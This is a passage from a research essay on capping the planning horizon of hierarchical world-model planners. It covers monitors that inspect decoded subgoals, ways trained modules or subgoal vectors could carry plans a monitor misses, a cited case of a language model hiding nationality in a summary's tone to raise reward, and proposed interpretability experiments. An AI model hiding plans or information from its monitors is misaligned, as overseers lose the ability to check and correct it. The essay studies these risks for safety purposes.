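- The **evaluation horizon** is how far ahead a consequence can be and still noticeably affect the score of a plan.
- The **internal horizon** is how far ahead the trained networks inside the planner look in their own activations.

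| Horizon | What determines it | Example without a cap | Example with a cap of one subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Number and length of the subgoals | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| Evaluation | Value function and discount | Weight of 0.37 at 1,000 steps | Weight of 0.37 at 1,000 steps |
| Internal | What the networks learned in training | Unknown | Unknown |

A cap on the top level directly limits only how far ahead that level searches, and it limits that distance in environment steps only if subgoals have a maximum length. An option can run for as long as its stopping rule allows. Director's manager can choose goals far more than eight steps away, and often learns to pick the most distant ones the worker can reach. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes a four-level planner in which one top-level step covers 40 environment steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that hierarchy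 makes long-range planning manageable by changing the unit of planning, not by predicting over more steps. A cap that counts only subgoals would therefore let a designer extend the horizon by making each subgoal longer.

A cap also needs to account for the lower level, which has its own search. In HWM's maze tests, the lower level normally searched 10 steps ahead. For the last 15 steps of an episode, the researchers switched off the top level and let the lower level aim directly at the goal with a horizon of 50 steps.

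Setting the top level's horizon to one could make existing software skip that level. In H-JEPA, the top level's horizon shrinks during an episode, and the planner skips the level when the horizon reaches one. The version of HWM that came with H-JEPA does the same and gives the final goal directly to the lower level. A permanent setting of one would therefore remove the top level's subgoals, leaving none for a person to inspect. In two of H-JEPA's four simulated tasks, the planner still measures distance to the goal in the skipped level's representation, so that part of the evaluation remains even without the top-level search.

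To shorten the evaluation horizon, designers would have to change how the planner scores plans. They could remove the value function and count only rewards within the search, or they could lower the discount. With a discount of 0.5 per subgoal, a reward ten subgoals away has a weight of about 0.001. If the planner scores plans by their distance from a goal image, designers could choose nearer goals. Any of these changes may make the planner worse at long tasks.

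None of these settings determines the internal horizon, since any of the planner's trained networks could plan implicitly. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaces HWM's top-level search with a small network, so a cap on search would barely apply to that level. The network receives the current state, the goal and the number of remaining subgoals, and its output determines which subgoal the existing world model predicts next. Xiang and Liu trained the network on recorded trajectories, treating the last state of each segment as the goal.

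In three of four simulated tasks, the new planner's success rate was 19 to 36 percentage points higher than HWM's, and in the fourth the rates were equal. The original search could update candidate plans up to 72,000 times per decision, whereas the new network and the world model need one pass each to produce the next subgoal. These results show that a trained network can replace the explicit search, but they don't show whether the network looks ahead internally or has learned which subgoals usually work.

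### What a cap does achieve

A capped planner still has a top level that people can monitor. Director can decode its goals into images. In one maze, the decoded goals show a purple wall, then the reward object, then a brown wall behind it. Hafner and colleagues suggest that people could use such images to investigate failures, and that a person or an automated monitor could sometimes intervene while the agent is running. In the worked example, a monitor could check each subgoal before the lower level starts its next ten steps.

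How much a monitor learns depends on the subgoal. When Director plays the video game Pong, the manager sets a higher score as the goal and leaves the worker to find a way to reach it. A monitor that sees this goal would learn what the system is trying to achieve, but nothing about how. An image of a goal can also leave out information that the goal contains, such as the robot's speed. H-JEPA's higher levels keep the four-legged robot's position but lose much of the detail about its legs, so a monitor would learn little from their subgoals about how the robot will move.

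Some subgoals are hard to interpret because the search exploits errors in the world model. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a top level to an existing flat planner and tested it on pushing a T-shaped block. In a two-subgoal test, the macro-actions that the search selected led to a predicted final state very close to the real one. But the first predicted state, which the lower level would receive as its subgoal, was about four times less accurate than with the recorded macro-actions. The decoded images were blurry and didn't match positions the block could reach. On 50-step tasks, this planner succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% when the lower level received real intermediate states as subgoals.

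A cap of one subgoal might reduce this problem. A search over several subgoals scores only the last predicted state, so it can miss a poor first subgoal. With a cap of one, the search scores the same state that it passes to the lower level, though it could still exploit errors in that prediction. Caselli and colleagues found that a horizon of one worked best for their hierarchical planner on 25-step tasks, although its 89.3% success rate was lower than the flat planner's 94.0%. They also found that keeping the search close to macro-actions from the training data, without a cap, made the subgoal images sharper and raised success on 50-step tasks to 48.7%.

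The hierarchy makes it possible to inspect subgoals and intervene, with or without a cap. HWM and H-JEPA pass down only the first subgoal and then plan again, even when they have searched much further ahead. The cap reduces explicit long-range search, which removes some information that a monitor could use. In the worked example, a monitor can see five predicted states covering the next 50 steps from the uncapped planner, but only one from the capped planner.

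## Can planning learned inside the modules reach past the cap?

A cap shortens the top level's search but leaves the planner's trained networks in place. The argument that those networks could plan past the cap has three premises:

1. A cap limits only the search that the designers built.
2. Trained networks can learn to look ahead in their own activations.
3. A hierarchical planner contains trained networks that the cap doesn't remove.

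If all three are true, the cap limits the whole planner only when its networks lack the capacity, incentive or memory to plan further. The cap alone therefore wouldn't guarantee such a limit, though the networks may still not plan past it.

### A blocked corridor

Suppose an agent has to put two boxes into storage. It can push the first box left or right, and either way the box reaches a storage square within 10 steps. The left square is nearer, but it lies in a corridor that the second box will have to pass through about 40 steps later. As in Sokoban, the agent can't pull a box back out.

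The top level sets a subgoal every 10 steps, so a cap of one subgoal limits its search to 10 steps. Within those 10 steps, both pushes store a box, and the left push does it sooner. An uncapped search over five subgoals covers 50 steps, so it can find that the left push blocks the corridor. If the capped agent pushes right because of the second box, it must be taking that box into account through something other than its search.

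### Testing the premises

The first premise is true almost by definition. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) presents its planner as a short algorithm that takes a world model, a cost measure and a horizon for each of two levels. The top level produces as many subgoals as its horizon allows, and the lower level pursues them in turn before the top level plans again. A designer could cap this planner by changing one of the two horizons, without changing the world models or cost measures.

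The premise needs qualifying if the cap also applies during training, because the cap then changes the network too. A network that learns from search results, as Leela did, would then have only short searches to learn from.

The second premise has good support from flat networks, including the chess and Sokoban networks described earlier. But nobody seems to have shown it for a module inside a working hierarchical planner, which is trained for a narrower task than a flat network and may receive a different training signal. The third premise holds for Director, HWM and H-JEPA, which all use trained networks at both levels.

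The modules need less capacity to plan for the corridor than they would to work out all 40 steps, many of which are walking. They only have to connect the second box, its route and one square in the corridor, and the Sokoban agent can extend several pieces of a route at once. A network trained on similar layouts may need even less computation.

The incentive depends on the reward each module is trained on. A top module trained on the reward for the whole level does better if it keeps the corridor open, but a lower module rewarded only for storing the first box by step 10 gains nothing from choosing the right-hand square.

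Memory is less important here because the agent can see the whole board. At every subgoal, its networks can work out again that the second box needs the corridor, and once the first box is on the right, the corridor stays open even if no network stores the reason. A planner without memory could therefore still plan past the cap. Memory would matter if the second box were in a room the agent had left and could no longer see.

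Distant consequences could affect a capped planner's choices through at least five routes: the top-level network, the value function, the lower level's memory, the subgoals and the world model.

### Lookahead in the top level's own pass

In some planners, a network proposes subgoals before the search begins, or replaces the search, as in Xiang and Liu's system. If this network learned from whole episodes, it might represent the second box's route and propose the right-hand square for that reason. The capped search would then only have to confirm that the agent can reach that square.

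A flat planner shows how well a network can guide behaviour towards a distant goal when the explicit plan is short. In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict the next action from the current image and a goal image, and another to predict the resulting state. The planner alternates between them to make a five-step plan, carries it out, and then takes a new observation. It never compares alternative plans. To train the action network, the researchers picked two moments from a recorded trajectory and had the network predict the action recorded at the earlier one, using the later one as the goal.

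In the hardest tests, the goal was a state 75 steps ahead in a recorded trajectory. The planner succeeded in 42% of trials pushing a T-shaped block and 96% of trials moving a cube. When Du and colleagues replaced the action network with an explicit search but kept the same learned representations, success fell to 24% and 76%. Each step in the plan may cover several movements, as in related planners, but even at five movements per step, the plan would reach only 25 steps ahead.

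These results don't show that the network looks ahead internally. It receives the goal as an input, so it doesn't have to infer what will matter later. It may have learned which action usually reduces a given kind of difference between two images. The block-pushing data also came from expert policies, so the network could copy a far-sighted action without computing why it helps.

The evidence would be stronger if a top-level network's activations represented the second box's route, and if changing that representation changed the network's choice of subgoal. Researchers have found similar evidence for chess moves in Leela in some positions, but Leela is a flat network and learned from the results of a search.

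### A value function that penalises blocked corridors

The earlier calculation showed that a cap can leave the weight of a distant reward unchanged if a value function estimates what follows the search. In the box example, the 10-step search produces two boards, one with the first box on the left, which is blocked, and one with it on the right. If similar boards usually led to failure in training, the value function scores the blocked board lower, and the capped planner pushes right.

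Planners with a value function almost certainly use this route to some extent, but how well it works depends on what the value function has learned.

Leela's value head, which learns from the final result of each game, offers a partial test. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that in 97.0% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. A planner that looked one move ahead and compared only those two positions would usually choose correctly. But the consequences were often only a few moves away. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate, and around half of those are mates in two. This shows that a learned evaluation can correct a short-sighted choice, but not that it can do so 40 steps in advance.

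Nobody appears to have measured how far ahead a hierarchical planner's value function remains accurate. The value function might also penalise every box in a corridor without representing the second box. This wouldn't count as planning, but distant failures encountered in training could still determine whether the planner makes a push that looks harmless within the capped search.

### A lower level that keeps its plan

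Subgoals usually leave some details open. If a subgoal requires only that the first box be in storage, the lower level can choose the side. A recurrent lower level might have formed a plan for the second box during an earlier subgoal, kept it in its internal state, and chosen the side that leaves the corridor clear.

The Sokoban agent does something similar within one network, since it can hold a plan for one box while it pushes another. But the agent Bush and colleagues studied learned from the reward for whole puzzles, which gave it an incentive to plan for every box that a lower level in a hierarchy may lack.

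Whether the lower level learns to plan past its current subgoal depends on how training assigns credit. Suppose it earns a point for each subgoal it reaches, and training adds up the points for the whole episode. Pushing left earns the first point but may lose a later one, when the top level sets the subgoal of moving the second box through the corridor. Training therefore rewards the lower level for planning past the current subgoal, even though each subgoal lasts only 10 steps. To prevent this, designers have to stop credit from passing from one subgoal to the next.

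No one seems to have published a comparison between a recurrent lower level that keeps its state between subgoals and one that loses it. Such a comparison would show whether the state carries useful plans in practice, or whether each new subgoal mostly replaces them.

### Subgoals with more than one meaning

In many planners, a subgoal is a vector of hundreds of numbers. Two such vectors might decode to the same image of a box in storage but lead the lower level to approach the box from different sides. One vector could therefore leave the agent in a better position for the second box.

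A subgoal vector can pass down information about what will matter later only if another network has already computed it. When that happens, a monitor that checks the decoded subgoals will miss part of the plan.

Du and colleagues show that training can adapt goal vectors to the network that uses them. They used errors in predicting actions to adjust both the goal vectors and the action network. When they kept these errors from changing the goal vectors, average success on three tasks fell from 82.5% to 78.5%. The vectors therefore seem to carry extra information that helps the action network, though nothing in the experiment suggests that this information concerns events after the goal.

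The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is closer to what is needed, although it has no hierarchical planner. Their language model encoded an applicant's nationality in the tone of a summary because this increased the reward from a later decision. Two levels of a planner might develop a similar code if both received credit for the final result. To show this, researchers would have to decode a later subgoal from an earlier subgoal vector, then change that part of the vector and see whether the lower level acts differently.

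### A world model trained on far-sighted behaviour

A world model can also learn foresight from its training data. Suppose it was trained on recordings of experts who kept corridors clear whenever they needed them later. If the model predicts actions as well as their results, it will tend to predict a push to the right. A 10-step search that favours likely behaviour would then favour that push too, even though the experts made it to keep a corridor clear for use 40 steps later.

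HWM's world model offers less opportunity for this because it predicts where a given macro-action leads, not which one an expert would choose. It should be able to predict the result of either push. But its predictions may be worse for pushes that are rare in the recordings, so designers sometimes keep the search close to recorded behaviour. Caselli and colleagues did this, but they didn't test whether their planner had inherited any foresight from the recordings.

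### Subgoals inside a flat model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a network trained on far-sighted behaviour can learn the longer structure of that behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, they trained flat models to predict the next action of agents pursuing goals. The training data contained what each agent saw and did, but no rewards or goal labels.

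One task used a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares, which an agent had to visit in a particular order. The colours formed four pairs, and visiting both colours of a pair in order counted as one subgoal. Training tasks combined three subgoals and the test task combined six, in an order that never appeared in training. In the other task, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to coloured areas by controlling its eight joints. The grid model was a six-layer transformer, and the robot model was a recurrent network.

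The researchers first trained linear probes to identify the subgoal an agent was pursuing. On the grid, accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probes became more confident as the model saw more of the agent's behaviour. So the model infers an aim that lasts for many steps, although it was trained to predict only one step at a time.

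Next, they tested whether they could control the model through this kind of information. For each subgoal *g*, they trained a matrix $U^{(g)}$ that changes the activations *e* at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

The rest of the model stayed fixed. When the researchers switched on the matrices in the right order, the model completed the longer test tasks at a high rate. The matrices worked best near the middle of the network, which suggests that the later layers translate a subgoal into individual actions.

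Kobayashi and colleagues then added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to find the subgoals without labels. It produces a short code $z_t$, which another part of the network turns into a matrix like the ones above. At each step, a learned switch $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 determines how far the code moves from its old value towards a new proposal $c_t$:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(c_t - z_{t-1})$$

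When the switch is near 0, the code stays the same, and when the switch is near 1, a new code replaces the old one. During this training, the metacontroller could see the whole recorded sequence, including later steps. It learned to keep one code for many steps and to switch almost exactly when the agent's subgoal changed.

Each code also had a modest effect outside the situation it came from. When the researchers inserted a code for "go to blue" at step 30 of the robot task, the robot reached its goal in 36% of trials, compared with 23% without the code. In a test that required an order of colours absent from training, inserting a code raised success from 10% to 24%.

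The codes were most useful for learning new tasks. The agent received a reward only if it completed the whole sequence, and randomly sampling individual actions succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Reinforcement learning that chose codes instead of single actions succeeded, because each choice lasted long enough to reach a subgoal.

This study supports the second premise by showing that a flat model can learn behaviour organised around subgoals, and that a small change to its activations can start a long sequence of actions. In the finished system, the flat model also serves as the lower level of a hierarchy. But the probes identified the current subgoal, not the next one, and the trained matrices may have added information that the model would not have used by itself. The study therefore doesn't show that the flat model prepares for anything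 beyond its current subgoal.

Another result suggests that this structure may not survive when both levels learn together. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment but let the flat model change along with the metacontroller. In most settings, the metacontroller switched only once, at the start, and later reinforcement learning almost never succeeded. Developers who train all of a planner's modules together therefore can't assume that it will contain internal subgoals.

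The single switch is also an extreme example of why a cap shouldn't count only subgoals. One code controlled the whole sequence, so a cap of one subgoal would have had no effect. This hierarchy performed badly on new tasks, but a more capable one could have the same structure.

### How strong is the case for the cap?

Most implicit planning that researchers have found is short-range or specific to a task. The language models with causal evidence of planning planned a few words ahead, or about one line of verse or code at most. Leela's lookahead fades around the seventh move. The Sokoban agent predicts its box moves much further ahead, but its network suits the puzzle unusually well and its training rewarded finishing the level. Someone who adds a cap to an ordinary planner could reasonably expect its modules to look only a little way past the cap.

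A network with fixed depth can also perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it answers. The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied could climb only five connections by its main method, one fewer than its number of layers. A top-level network that makes one pass every 10 steps has a similar limit. It may recognise a blocked corridor, but a puzzle with several boxes that depend on one another could require more operations in sequence than its layers can perform.

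The lower level is easier to restrict. While a subgoal is active, the lower-level search used by Xiang and Liu plans two blocks of five actions and scores only how close the second block ends to the subgoal, so later events don't affect the score. A lower level trained with the same kind of reward would gain little by devoting capacity to the second box. Designers can also erase its internal state whenever a subgoal ends.

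A module may compute something about the corridor without acting on it. Some language models encode a rhyme at a position where changing the encoding has almost no effect, and Leela's last layers sometimes discard a correct move that its lookahead helped to find.

Together, these points make a good case that a planner can have a short horizon as a whole. But the cap itself provides very few of them:

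| Restriction | Does the cap impose it? | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only short searches to learn from | Yes, if the cap also applies in training | Lookahead copied from a long search |
| Few layers and no recurrence | No | Lookahead within the modules |
| No credit for the lower level after its subgoal | No | Preparation for later subgoals |
| Memory reset between subgoals | No | Plans stored in the lower level |
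| No value function, or a steep discount | No | The weight of distant rewards |
| A small, fixed set of subgoals | No | Extra information in subgoals |
| Training data without far-sighted behaviour | No | Foresight copied from experts |

If the top level must choose from 16 fixed subgoals, each choice can carry at most $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, while a vector of hundreds of numbers can carry much more. But 4 bits are enough to distinguish "store the box on the left" from "store the box on the right". A small set of subgoals therefore prevents the top level from passing down hidden detail, but it can still choose a subgoal for its distant consequences.

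Resetting memory has a similar weakness. It erases what the lower level stores, but the board still reflects earlier pushes, and the top level may have its own state. Resetting every recurrent module would work better, but it would also erase useful information about places the agent can no longer see.

The short planning horizons found so far were observed in current networks and could grow, since designers didn't impose them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newer models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This doesn't measure its planning horizon, but it suggests that results from older and smaller models may not hold for long.

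A cap applied during training could also push planning into the modules. Suppose the whole planner receives a reward for storing both boxes. An uncapped search can protect the corridor by itself, so the planner gains less reward when the networks learn about it. With a 10-step search, any network that learns to favour the right-hand square earns the planner more reward. The cap removes long searches that the networks could copy, but it may increase the benefit of learning lookahead from reward. No available evidence settles which effect is larger.

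A planner with every restriction in the table would be much more likely to have a short horizon as a whole, but it would also tend to push the first box left and block the corridor. Designers can't keep all the benefits of foresight on such tasks while preventing distant consequences from affecting the planner's choices. At best, a person could supply the foresight by rejecting the left-hand subgoal.

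### An experiment that would test the cap

No one appears to have published an experiment that caps a hierarchical planner and then checks whether its modules represent events beyond the cap. The closest studies vary related horizons and measure how well the planner does. Caselli and colleagues tried different top-level horizons, and their basic hierarchical planner's success rate fell to 15.3% when the goal was 75 steps away. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) trained low-level world models to predict between one and 10 steps ahead, had a planner use them to reach goals 25, 50 and 100 steps away, and measured success and prediction error. Neither study tested whether a module represented later events and used that representation to choose the present action.

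A direct test could use pairs of box-pushing levels. In one level of each pair, the second box has to go through the corridor about 40 steps later. In the other, its target is on the near side, so the corridor doesn't matter and the left-hand square is the better choice because it is closer. Everything that the agent can reach in the first 10 steps is the same in both levels. For a corridor needed after *d* steps, researchers could measure the planner's reach as

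$$R(d) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{corridor needed}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{corridor not needed})$$

This is 1 if the agent always chooses correctly and 0 if the second box has no effect on its choice. An agent that follows a simple rule such as "never block a corridor" also scores 0, because it pushes right in both levels. By varying *d* from 10 to 80 steps, the researchers could find the distance at which the effect disappears.

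They would train some planners with a cap of one subgoal and others with a search over five, then test every planner at both search lengths. If a planner trained with the long search still chose correctly with the short one, that would show that its modules had retained useful foresight. Planners capped throughout would show what the modules can learn without a long search. Further versions could remove the value function, reset the lower level's memory or stop credit at each subgoal.

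Correct choices alone wouldn't show which module was responsible, so the researchers would probe each module before the first push to predict the second box's route. They would need the same controls as earlier studies, including probes on the raw board and on untrained networks, because the second target's position already reveals part of the route.

Activation patching would be the decisive step. The researchers would run the planner on one level of a pair and copy in activations from the other, one module at a time. If the agent changes its push only when the value function's activations change, the value function carries the information about the corridor. To test the lower level, researchers could replace its memory at the end of a subgoal. They could also swap two subgoal vectors that decode to the same image, which should make no difference if the image shows everything the lower level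 uses. As a control, they would patch between levels that differ in something equally visible but irrelevant, such as the position of a wall that no box needs to pass.

To test the world model, the researchers would need two sets of recordings, one of experts who keep the corridor clear when they will need it and one of agents that push boxes without regard to what comes later. If two otherwise identical planners reach different distances under the same cap, the recordings account for at least part of the difference.

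If a capped planner chose the correct side across new pairs of levels, and changing one module's information about the second box reversed its choice, this would show that the cap had failed to bound that planner. It would provide little evidence about how often other planners exceed the cap.

### Why finding nothing would be weak evidence

Even if probes and patching found no trace of the corridor, the information might still be present in a form the researchers didn't test. It could be spread across several modules, or appear only in levels that look different from the ones they built. Many results on implicit planning depend heavily on the task, so a planner that ignores one kind of corridor could still look ahead in another setting.

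Current tools can't rule out that planning learned inside the modules reaches past the cap. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but has shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text now contribute to the company's monitoring, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

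The text-producing tool that found "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6 shows one reason for caution. Its training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain. If a description leaves out the corridor, the planner might not use the corridor, or the tool might simply have been able to reconstruct the activations well enough without mentioning it.

A network can also keep information that tests of its behaviour no longer reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A planner that has learned to behave as though its horizon were short might also retain the ability to plan further ahead.

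Cammarata is more optimistic about the tools, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls this a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways. Even if most neurons have a clear meaning, a plan could depend on how thousands of them interact, so knowing what each one means wouldn't rule out a plan.

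The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), similarly says that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, but that a failure to do so "tells us little".

How little depends on how often the tools find plans that exist. Suppose *p* is the probability, before the experiment, that a capped planner looks past its cap, and *s* is the share of such cases that the tools detect. If they never raise a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

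$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If *p* is 50% and *s* is 60%, a negative result lowers the probability only to 29%. If the tools detected 95% of cases, the probability would fall to 5%.

Researchers could estimate *s* by first testing planners they had trained to prepare for the corridor. Small networks would make this easier, since Taufeeque and colleagues traced much of their Sokoban agent's planning to individual weights. But a plan trained into a network may be easier to find than one that arises on its own, so this estimate would probably be too high.
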